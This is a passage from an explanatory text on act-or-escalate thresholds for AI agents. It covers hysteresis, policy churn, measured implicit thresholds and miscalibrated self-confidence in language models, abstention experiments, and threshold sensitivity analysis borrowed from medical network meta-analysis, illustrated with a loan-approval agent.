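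### Hysteresis and holding times

Designers can make a system switch less often in two common ways. One is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leave it unchanged in between. The other is a minimum holding time, which requires the system to keep a new action for a set period before switching again.

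Suppose the loan agent now manages a credit line. Every hour it either approves the borrower's withdrawal itself or escalates it, with the same costs as before (1 for escalating and 4 for a wrong approval). The table compares three rules:

- One threshold: the agent acts when p is above 0.75 and escalates when it is below.
- Hysteresis: the agent starts escalating when p falls below 0.72, and goes back to acting when p rises above 0.78.
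- Holding time: the agent uses the 0.75 threshold but has to keep each new action for at least four hours.

| Hour | p | One threshold | Hysteresis | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | Act | Act | Act |
| 2 | 0.74 | Escalate | Act | Escalate |
| 3 | 0.76 | Act | Act | Escalate |
| 4 | 0.73 | Escalate | Act | Escalate |
| 5 | 0.76 | Act | Act | Escalate |
| 6 | 0.77 | Act | Act | Act |
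| 7 | 0.60 | Escalate | Escalate | Act |
| 8 | 0.61 | Escalate | Escalate | Act |
| 9 | 0.60 | Escalate | Escalate | Act |
| 10 | 0.62 | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |

The single threshold switches five times, the holding time three times and hysteresis once. If the values of p are correct, hysteresis loses 0.12 in total by acting in hours 2 and 4. Switching can also cause a loss, for example when a new reviewer has to read the file from the beginning. If each switch causes a loss of k, the single threshold loses 5k and hysteresis loses k + 0.12, so hysteresis loses less when k is above 0.03. If the dips in hours 2 and 4 were only noise and the true p was 0.76, hysteresis was right to act in those hours and lost nothing by doing so.

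Both methods can slow the response to a real change. In hour 7, p drops to 0.60, but under the holding rule the agent has just switched back to acting and can't escalate until hour 10. Over those three hours, it loses 1.76 more than it would have by escalating. With hysteresis, the agent responds to this large drop at once but may never respond to a small one. If p fell to 0.73 and stayed there, the agent would keep acting and lose 0.08 every hour. A wider band prevents more switches but allows larger losses. With a lower threshold of 0.65, the agent could lose up to 0.40 an hour without ever escalating.

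A designer can limit this loss by delaying the switch in one direction only. For example, the agent could escalate as soon as p falls below 0.75 but resume acting only when p rises above 0.80. In the table's ten hours, it would switch once, in hour 2, and lose 0.16 by escalating in hours 3, 5 and 6. It would already be escalating when the real drop came. This design suits cases where a wrong action is irreversible and an unnecessary escalation only takes up someone's time.

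The one-second suppression in the Tempe car delayed the protective action in this way. Uber's group had added it because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where such errors are expected. But it objected that the suppression removed a layer of protection, especially when combined with the rule against braking just to soften a crash. After the crash, Uber's group shortened the suppression in stages and then removed it. The group reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

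### Policy churn during training

An agent that is still learning can also change its action in a situation that hasn't changed, because every training update alters its scores. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happens on 15 Atari games by comparing the agent's highest-scoring action before and after a single update, in states from its stored experience. In a typical run of a DQN agent, one update changed that action in about 10% of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

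At that rate, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its best-scored action about a million times in each state, on average. Most of these changes can't be improvements. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, each update still changed the best-scored action in about 5% of states. Many flips are harmless, for instance when the agent presses a different direction while its character is falling and can't move. But if a lender keeps training its agent, two successive versions could produce the same average results while treating some applicants differently.

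Schaul and colleagues attribute churn mainly to noisy updates in a deep network. The network uses the same weights for all states, so an update based on 32 stored experiences shifts the scores in every state. Small action gaps also contribute. When they used advantage learning, the gap-widening rule that Bellemare and colleagues had tested on Atari, churn fell substantially.

Reducing churn can also hurt learning. In one experiment, the agent chose its actions with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames (about 7,500 updates), and its scores fell in some games. When the researchers also removed the random actions that an ε-greedy agent takes, learning often collapsed. Removing only the random actions did much less harm, which suggests that churn had been making the agent try different actions and gather varied experience. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates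 kept most of this benefit, so the agent had far more churn than it needed for exploration.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found that less churn usually helps. They argue that unintended changes in an agent's value estimates and in its policy feed into each other over successive updates. Their method adds a penalty to the training objective:

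λ × average of [Q(s, a) now − Q(s, a) one update ago]²

The average covers a separate batch of states and actions that the current update isn't training on, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A similar penalty applies to changes in the policy. Across 20 simulated tasks and 8 fixed datasets, the method reduced churn and improved learning in most cases, although some gains were slight and a few scores fell.

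The two results are compatible because the experiments reduced churn in different ways. Schaul and colleagues held the acting policy fixed for thousands of updates, which made the agent's experience less varied. Tang and Berseth made each update less disruptive, but the agent kept acting with its newest network. On the fixed datasets, the agent gathered no new experience, so churn couldn't have helped it explore, and reducing churn still raised most of the scores.

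## Decision thresholds that models follow without stating them

A language-model agent with no threshold in its code still has an implicit one, which its decisions reveal. A lender that uses such an agent without measuring this threshold doesn't know how large a risk of error it is accepting.

### Reading a threshold from behaviour

To find the implicit threshold, a tester gives the agent many cases, tells it how likely its prediction is to be right in each one, and records how often it escalates at each probability. Real agents rarely switch between always escalating and never escalating at a single probability, so the tester takes the threshold to be the probability at which the agent escalates half the time.

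This 50% point gives the location of the switch but not its steepness. An S-shaped curve describes both:

P(escalate) = 1 / (1 + exp((p − T)/τ))

T is the 50% point, and a larger τ makes the switch more gradual. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fit curves like this to language models and call τ the policy temperature. The table shows how often two agents escalate if both have T = 0.75.

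| Probability of being right | Steep switch (τ = 0.02) | Gradual switch (τ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 99.9% | 68% |
| 0.78 | 18% | 46% |
| 0.90 | under 0.1% | 32% |

Both agents have the threshold that a lender with R = 4 wants. But the gradual agent acts on a third of the loans at 0.60 and escalates a third of those at 0.90. Moving T would reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

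### The thresholds of eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured implicit thresholds in eight models, one smaller and one larger from each of four families. The models predicted human decisions recorded in four datasets: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

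Each case took two turns of conversation. In the first, the model read the case and a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. It then made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers ran 250 cases per condition and said nothing about costs in the basic version. (The stated accuracy is the model's own chance of being right only if it predicts what the rule predicts.)

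Every model escalated less overall as the stated accuracy rose, although several of the curves went up in places. The researchers estimated each model's threshold by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates from all four datasets and finding where the line crossed 50%. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio that would justify each threshold under the loan rule, R = 1/(1 − threshold).

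| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates far less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A lender that swaps one model for another in the same family could therefore move its threshold by 25 to 38 percentage points without changing the prompt.

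The models weren't given the costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself, but they would be expensive for a lender with R = 4. If p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a sharp threshold at 56% raises the average cost per loan from a minimum of 0.75 to 0.89, and one at 92% raises it to 0.87. Escalating every loan costs 1 per loan.

A threshold over 100% comes from extending the line beyond the range of possible accuracies. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases at a stated accuracy of 60%, and 70% of cases at 90%. The line falls by two-thirds of a point for each point of accuracy, so it reaches 50% at an accuracy of 120%. According to this line, the model would still escalate most cases if it were certain to be right. The exact threshold also means little when the line is this flat, because an error of 5 points in the line's height moves the threshold by 7.5 points.

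The straight line also hides how sharply a model switches. Pooling the datasets can hide this too, since a model that switches sharply at 60% on hotel bookings and at 90% on loans would look like one that switches gradually. There is some evidence that the subject affects how often models escalate. On a fifth dataset, of ethical dilemmas for a self-driving car, which the researchers left out of the main results, even Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% of cases, and the other five models tested escalated between 84% and 98%.

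The paper has two inconsistencies. It reports a shared threshold of about 54% for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, then separate thresholds of 53% and 56%. Its introduction also links a lower threshold to more escalation, which is the reverse of its definition. These inconsistencies don't affect the main finding, because the differences between models are much larger.

### What the models believe about their own accuracy

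An agent's decision depends on its accuracy as well as its threshold, and if no accuracy is stated, the agent has to estimate its own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred this estimate by removing the sentence that stated the accuracy and measuring the escalation rate again. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without the sentence and when told that its accuracy is 90%, they conclude that its own estimate is 90%.

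By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. Mixtral is the most confident model but also one of the two most reluctant to act, so a model that rates its own accuracy highly isn't necessarily more willing to act.

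An average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but in individual conditions it underestimated itself by up to 38 points (on loans) and overestimated itself by up to 27 (on Wikipedia comments).

The method assumes that a model uses the same cut-off whether or not it has been given a number. If the accuracy sentence itself makes a model more willing to act, for instance because it sounds authoritative, the inferred belief is wrong.

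### Stating the costs and allowing time to reason

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. They also tested the effect of letting the models reason longer before replying. The table shows how often each model made the best choice for R = 4, given the stated accuracy.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
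| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

(The paper prints the effect of stating the costs to Qwen as −1.9 points, but its own figures give +1.9.)

For Qwen, stating the costs and turning on reasoning each did little alone, but together they added 16.8 points. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju explain that reasoning lets the model use the cost information, and that reasoning without costs mostly made it act more often. GPT-5-mini's separate gains of 11.1 and 8.5 points add up to 19.6, close to the 22.4 it gained from both, so the two changes worked almost independently for this model. The paper's introduction says that stating the costs has no effect alone, which is true only of Qwen. GPT-5-mini can't turn its reasoning off completely, so it may have been reasoning about the costs whenever they were stated.

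Even the best result leaves about one choice in eight wrong, on a task where the prompt contains both numbers the model needs.

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that wrote out the calculation: take the accuracy from the prompt, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply by R, and compare the result with 1. They trained on three of the datasets with cost ratios from 2 to 50 and kept the film ratings for testing. The trained model scored 100% on every dataset, including the films, apart from one error in a case where R(1 − p) was exactly 1. That is an exact tie, so the error is only a departure from the researchers' convention. (The score for that set of cases is 98.3%. With the 300 cases the paper states, that would be five errors, whereas a single error would fit 60 cases.)

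The model had learned to do arithmetic on a number in the prompt, but not to judge its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the accuracy sentence, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. Its score fell to about 84%, and even that overstates the model's ability, because at R = 50 the threshold is 98% and any made-up figure in that range leads to the same decision. At R = 4, where the decision depends on the figure, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

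### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model that escalates more after reading a rule may be following the rule, or it may only be reacting to the mention of escalating. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these explanations for models that could answer a factual question or abstain. The prompt stated a threshold t, and the scoring gave 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, abstaining loses 0.25 compared with a correct answer and a wrong answer loses 1, the same ratio of 4 as in the loan agent's case.

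Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. On 500 of the questions, Moon varied the stated threshold and a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
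| With the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the reply line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold. Other wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. A sentence that allowed the model to say it didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention, while a request for a short reply produced 9%.

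Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the reply line, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Moon can't observe a model's belief about its answer, so the study relies on two conditions that any compliant model must meet if its beliefs don't depend on the stated threshold, t. The share of questions it answers can't increase as t rises, and it can't answer a question that it abstained on at a lower threshold. A model that gives its answer a 60% chance of being correct should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at 0.75 and 0.9. If it abstains at 0.75 but answers at 0.9, no fixed belief can explain both choices.

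Without the reply line, the models broke the second condition on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model did so on 40.1%. Moon points out that stating the threshold might change a model's belief, and that noise in the decisions could add reversals. Changing "75%" to "90%" also changes the wording, which can flip a choice on its own.

Meeting both conditions doesn't prove compliance either, because a model that always abstains meets them. With the reply line, the models came close to always abstaining. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on about 97% of questions at t = 0.5, which would be compliant if it gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct.

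These results come from small models and short factual questions. Moon notes that Kalai and colleagues, who proposed the scoring rule, tested four frontier models and found that they did abstain more as t rose. All four still scored worse than a model that always abstains when t was 0.75 or 0.9.

### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model could fail to follow the threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy. Moon therefore ran a test in which the prompt showed a question and the model's own earlier answer, stated the chance that the answer was correct, gave the threshold rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

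If the stated chance is between 60% and 85%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.9. If the chance is 20%, 40% or 95%, it makes the same choice at both thresholds. Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 in the 60–85% cases, then subtracted the fall in the other cases. A model scores 1 if it follows the rule perfectly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

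A model can score low because its threshold is in the wrong place or because it switches too gradually. Even a model whose 50% points were all correct would score only 0.22 if it switched gradually enough. Moon fitted curves to separate the two problems and found both. For the final OLMo 3 model, the 50% points were 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68 at stated thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They rose with the stated threshold, but by 0.13 instead of 0.40. For the final Tulu 3 model, they fell as the stated threshold rose. OLMo 2 responded so little to the stated chance that its 50% points are not meaningful.

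Some models' decisions also depended on their own belief about the answer. In Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, this belief, measured separately, influenced the decision about as much as the stated probability did, whereas OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability. A tester who supplies a probability therefore can't assume that the model adopts it. When Moon replaced the real question with an abstract description of the situation, the average score rose to 0.182, and the three Tulu 3 models scored between 0.30 and 0.51. A model seems to be less responsive to the rule when its own answer is present.

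A model that follows a rule when the prompt states the probability may not follow it on ordinary questions. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when the prompt supplied the probability, but raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A designer can avoid the problem by letting ordinary code make the comparison. Moon's version works as follows:

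1. The model answers every question, with an instruction never to abstain.
2. In a fresh conversation, the model says whether that answer is true or false, and the code reads the probability it gives to "true".
3. The code converts this number into an estimated chance of being right, using a set of questions with known answers.
4. The code releases the answer if the estimate is above t, and otherwise abstains.

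This guarantees that the system never answers more questions as t rises. It answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while the prompt with the reply line led to answers on 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold.

The guarantee covers how often the system answers but not the quality of its answers. At t = 0.5, the external threshold scored 0.067 more per question than the reply line. Most of that gain probably came from answering more questions, because the external threshold wasn't clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. At t = 0.75 the advantage was 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero, and at t = 0.9 it was 0.006. The conversion in step 3 also used labelled questions from the same test set, which a real deployment wouldn't have.

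When Moon used labelled questions from TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, the external threshold failed. At t = 0.75, it answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored 0.066 below always abstaining. The score relative to always abstaining is the share answered times (accuracy − t), so only about 52% of its answers were right. The code had estimated that each had a more than 75% chance of being right. In the other direction, from PopQA to TriviaQA, the external threshold abstained too often but still beat the reply line at t = 0.5.

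The conversion sets where the cut-off falls in the model's ranking of its answers without changing the ranking itself, and the right place for the cut-off differed between the datasets. A lender that calibrated its agent on salaried applicants, then used it on self-employed ones, could make the same mistake, and the code would still report that every approval had passed the threshold.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to follow thresholds, using examples of when to answer and when to abstain at t = 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as t rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 5% at 0.75. But when the prompt also requested a short reply, it went back to answering 93% of questions at 0.75. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model was far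 more reliable, probably because it had the accuracy in its prompt and wrote out the comparison, whereas Moon's model had to judge its own accuracy and reply directly.

### Evidence that models use their own confidence

Kumaran and colleagues found that models weigh their confidence, even if they ignore stated thresholds. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that encouraged caution.

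GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any alternative tested, including how hard the question was and whether Wikipedia had relevant text. Confidence was measured before the model could abstain, so the decision to abstain can't have influenced it.

The paper estimates that GPT-4o's implicit threshold is about 77% confidence and that the model switches gradually around it (a policy temperature of 20 percentage points). The steepness of the switch is better supported than its location. The 77% comes from a fit that also includes difficulty, and the published coefficients for a fit on confidence alone give a 50% point of about 56%.

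A correlation could still arise if something else drives both confidence and abstention, so they also changed confidence directly in another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's internal activity separately over 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it wasn't, and used the difference between the averages as a direction for "more confident". On 500 other questions, they pushed the model's activity along that direction or against it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, about 28% with no push, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. As confidence rose, the model answered more questions, but its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

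The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than it looks, because their measure of the shift nearly restates the outcome. They measure the shift as the rise in the probability of the best answer minus the rise in the probability of abstaining, and the model abstains whenever abstaining has the highest probability. They also chose the two sets of 25 questions partly by how likely the model was to abstain, so the direction may reflect some reluctance to abstain as well as confidence.

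### How both findings can hold

Using confidence and obeying a stated threshold are separate abilities. An agent with a fixed implicit threshold of 0.77 abstains more when its confidence falls, but behaves the same whether the threshold stated in the prompt is 0.5 or 0.9. It would show both the pattern Kumaran and colleagues found when they changed confidence and the pattern Moon found when changing the threshold.

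Moon's data fit this explanation. With the reply line, the models answered fewer than one question in ten at every threshold, but got 81% to 84% of those right. When told never to abstain, they got 47% of the questions right. The models were therefore choosing questions they were likely to get right, even though the stated threshold had almost no effect on how many they answered.

The two studies do differ on whether stated thresholds have any effect. Kumaran and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to answer only above a threshold that they varied from 0% to 100%, and it abstained more as the threshold rose. It followed the instruction loosely. According to their fitted rule, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when

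stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. If the prompt says 50%, the model needs a confidence of about 82% before it answers half the time, and if the prompt says 75%, it needs about 96%. Its real cut-off starts too high and moves by 14 points when the instruction moves by 25. In Gemma the multiplier was 0.66, so its cut-off moved by more than the instruction did.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues tested models with at least 27 billion parameters, and in three of Moon's model families, the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. The choice of prompt probably matters too. The instructions that worked for GPT-4o had no significant effect on Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also dropped a Llama model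 from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. These choices suit a study of how abstention works, but the results can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary prompt produces it. Running the same models under both studies' prompts would explain the disagreement better than comparing the published figures.

### What a threshold test can diagnose

A lender whose agent escalates the wrong loans can use these methods to narrow down the cause. The lender needs to vary the stated accuracy and the stated costs separately, and also run the agent without a stated accuracy.

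| What the lender sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Escalation falls as the stated accuracy rises, but crosses 50% in the wrong place | Wrong threshold |
| The 50% point stays put when the stated costs change | A fixed threshold that ignores the costs |
| The 50% point is right with a stated accuracy, but the agent escalates the wrong loans without one | Wrong estimate of its own accuracy |
| Escalation hardly changes with the stated accuracy or the costs | The agent uses neither |

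An agent that escalates nearly everything looks the same whether it ignores the numbers or has a very high threshold. The lender can check which is true by stating an accuracy of 99% and a low cost of error.

If an agent doesn't state its estimated accuracy, its behaviour can't show whether the estimate or the threshold is wrong. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 0.05 acts on the same loans as one whose threshold is 0.05 too low, but the first needs recalibrating and the second needs a new threshold. There may also be no single estimate to correct. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, the confidence a model stated in words helped predict whether it abstained, even after they accounted for the probability of its answer, although stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right less well than that probability did.

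Different assumptions can also lead to the same threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* shows that the best threshold is q − 1/R, where q is the probability that the person who receives escalated cases is right and R is the cost ratio. Qwen3.5-397B's threshold of 81% would suit a cost ratio of 5.3 with a reviewer who is never wrong, or a cost ratio of 10 with a reviewer who is right 91% of the time. To tell which assumptions the model is using, a lender has to change one of them in the prompt, such as the reviewer's stated error rate, and see whether the 50% point moves.

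## How far an assumption can move before the choice changes

The loan agent acts at p = 0.78 because its designer set the cost of a wrong approval at R = 4. If the true cost is 4.2, acting is still the better choice, but if it is 5, the agent should escalate. Threshold analysis starts by calculating the value at which the choice changes, called the break-even value. The analyst then judges whether the true value could plausibly lie beyond it, which requires evidence about how wrong the assumption could be.

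### Break-even values for one loan

To find a break-even value, the lender sets the costs of the two actions equal and solves for one assumption while keeping the others fixed. Acting costs R × 0.22 and escalating costs 1, so the break-even value of R is 1/0.22, or about 4.55.

| Assumption | Value in use | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong approval | 4 | 4.55 |
| Probability that the prediction is right | 0.78 | 0.75 |
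| Cost of escalating | 1 | 0.88 |
| Probability that the reviewer is right | 1 | None |

The last assumption has no break-even value because a less reliable reviewer only makes escalating more expensive, so acting stays ahead.

A more useful way to rank these assumptions than by percentages is to compare each distance with the error the lender could realistically have made. If wrong approvals have cost 3 to 6 times as much as a review, a break-even value of 4.55 is well within the plausible range. Percentages are a poor way to rank the assumptions because they depend on which probability is used. A fall in p from 0.78 to 0.75 is a change of about 4%, but it also raises the chance of error from 0.22 to 0.25, a change of about 14%.

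The same comparison works for the data behind p. Suppose p is the share of 100 similar predictions that turned out right, so each outcome moves p by 0.01. If three of the 78 predictions recorded as right were actually wrong, the two actions tie, and a fourth such error makes escalating better. Chance alone could also account for the gap between 0.78 and 0.75, because the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.70 to 0.86. The lender would need about 730 past cases for an interval around 0.78 to exclude 0.75.

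### Changing two assumptions at once

A choice can survive every change to a single assumption and still flip when two assumptions change together.

| p | R | Expected cost of acting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 4 | 0.88 | Act |
| 0.765 | 4 | 0.94 | Act |
| 0.78 | 4.3 | 0.95 | Act |
| 0.765 | 4.3 | 1.01 | Escalate |

Acting starts 0.12 ahead. Either change alone removes about half of that lead, but the two together remove slightly more than all of it, so the choice changes.

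The break-even pairs of p and R form the agent's decision boundary, the curve p = 1 − 1/R, which passes through p = 0.767 at R = 4.3. Changing one assumption at a time misses the smaller changes that can reach this boundary together. R alone would have to rise by 13.6%, but a 6.6% rise is enough if the chance of error also rises by 6.6%. If the lender has also overestimated the cost of escalating, errors of about 4.3% in all three assumptions are enough.

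Errors in two assumptions can also cancel. Suppose R is 5 and the reviewer is right only 95% of the time. The expected loss is 1.10 from acting and 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25 from escalating, so the agent should still act. With a perfect reviewer, the expected loss from escalating would be 1, and escalating would be better.

When the lender knows which option a higher value of each assumption always favors, it can check a whole range of values with one calculation. The cost of acting rises with R and falls with p, so the worst case is the highest plausible R with the lowest plausible p. If acting is still cheaper in that case, it is cheaper throughout the range. This test is strict because the worst values of several unrelated assumptions rarely occur together.

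Analysts often don't test what happens when several assumptions change at once. Chan and Maaz (2024), in *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry*, cite a review of cost-effectiveness studies in which 86% varied one assumption at a time and only 45% varied several together. One reason is the amount of computation required, since trying ten values for each of six assumptions takes a million combinations.

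### Thresholds for treatment recommendations

Threshold analysis is especially well developed in medicine. When the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines, it often has to choose among many treatments, although each trial compares only a few. Researchers combine the trials in a network meta-analysis. If one trial compares A with B and another compares B with C, together they provide indirect evidence about how A compares with C. The simplest rule is then to recommend the treatment with the best estimated effect.

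Any of the trials could be biased, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, calculate how far each trial's result could move before the recommendation changes:

1. Find the best treatment's lead over each rival.
2. Find the influence of the trial's result on each lead, meaning how much the lead changes when the result rises by one unit. (A table called the influence matrix gives the effect of every result on every treatment's estimate, and the influence on a lead is the difference between two of its entries.)
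3. Divide each lead by its influence and reverse the sign. This gives the change in the result at which that rival draws level.
4. Take the smallest positive change and the smallest negative one. The recommendation stands for any change between them, and the rival that draws level at each end becomes the new recommendation.

Suppose the best treatment leads A by 0.6 and B by 0.3. Raising one trial's result by 1 raises the lead over A by 0.5 and lowers the lead over B by 0.1. A ties with the best treatment if the result falls by 1.2, and B ties with it if the result rises by 3. B trails by less, but an error in this trial is more likely to put A ahead. Each of these distances is the gap divided by its steepness, like the robustness radius, but measures a change in a piece of evidence instead of the agent's input.

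Phillippo and colleagues applied the method to 14 trials of six thrombolytic (clot-dissolving) treatments. The measure was the log odds ratio of death, which is lower for better treatments. Only one trial compared treatment 6 directly with treatment 3, the recommended one, and it found almost no difference. Moving its result by 0.01 was enough to make treatment 6 the recommendation. For several other trials, no remotely plausible change in the result altered the recommendation.

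Changing two results together affected both which treatment became the best and how large a change was needed. One trial compared treatments 3 and 4 with treatment 1, so a flaw in its design could have distorted both results. Raising the result for treatment 3 by 0.12 made treatment 4 the best. Raising the result for treatment 3 by 0.14 and the result for treatment 4 by 0.02 made treatment 5 the best, because treatments 3 and 4 both looked worse. Changing only the result for treatment 4 would have taken a shift of 5.28 to make treatment 5 the best.

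A bias shared by several trials can change the choice even if the bias in any single trial would not. To find its threshold, the analyst adds up the influences of all the affected results before dividing. A lender could do the same for all the figures from one credit bureau.

### Deciding which changes are plausible

The model determines the thresholds, but the analyst still has to judge how large an error could be. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) made this judgement for two published networks in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*. They used an earlier version of the method, and it reruns the whole analysis with 20 altered values for each comparison between two treatments.

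The first network covered weight-loss diets. Low-fat diets came out best, with an average weight loss after a year 7.88 kg greater than with no diet. Caldwell and colleagues took 1 kg as the largest plausible bias. A bias of that size in any one of 3 of the 10 comparisons could change the recommendation to low-carbohydrate diets.

The second network covered drugs for osteoporosis, with hip fractures as the outcome. They set the limit on plausible bias at 0.5 on the log odds scale, which multiplies an odds ratio by about 1.65. For 6 of the 16 comparisons, bias within that limit could change the recommendation. But they consider 0.5 high for an outcome as easy to verify as a hip fracture. With a limit of 0.4 the count falls to three, and with 0.3 it falls to one. These counts aren't probabilities, so 6 out of 16 doesn't mean a 38% chance that the recommendation is wrong.

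Caldwell and colleagues also checked whether each altered value was consistent with the other evidence. Moving one diet comparison by 4.5 kg would have changed the recommendation, but the altered value contradicted the other trials, raising a measure of misfit to 20.4, when a good fit would be close to 10. A lender can make the same check. An assumed p of 0.60 would change the agent's choice, but that value is hard to believe if 780 of 1,000 similar predictions were right.

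That diet comparison was rated "low" under GRADE, a widely used system for assessing the quality of medical evidence, yet only an implausibly large bias would have affected the recommendation. In both networks, the ratings had no apparent relation to the thresholds. Anyone auditing an AI system may likewise find that its choice depends on fairly good data and not on the worst data.

Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019), in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*, re-examined a NICE guideline on social anxiety with 41 treatments and 100 studies. Only 5 of its 84 direct comparisons had thresholds below 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect in this field. A bias shared across studies was also unlikely to change the recommendation. The studies would have to overstate the benefit of every psychological treatment by at least 1.54 standard deviations, which would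 mean that most of those treatments were actually harmful.

The migraine guideline was much more sensitive. The researchers' rule recommended any drug that prevented at least half a headache day a month compared with placebo and came within half a day of the best drug. Three drugs qualified, but a change of 0.09 days a month (about two hours) in one comparison would have added a fourth. Bias was unlikely to cause this, because trials tend to exaggerate a drug's benefit over placebo and the change would have to go the other way. Random error could go either way, so the recommendation was still uncertain. An analyst therefore has to consider the direction of a plausible error as well as its size.

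(Both examples use rules based only on how well the treatments work. NICE's final recommendations also considered cost-effectiveness, for which exact thresholds are available only in simple economic models. The researchers have also piloted the method while NICE was developing another guideline.)

*Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* reports a similar contrast in programmes to prevent accidents among young children at home. It found the recommendation on preventing falls to be robust, but a small change in the evidence on preventing poisoning could have put a different programme first.

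### Applying the method to an AI system

These steps work for the loan rule because a formula specifies how the costs and probabilities determine the action. If a language-model agent has no such formula, a tester can't compute an influence matrix but can still change the assumptions, such as the costs in the prompt, and rerun the agent, as Caldwell and colleagues did with their analysis.

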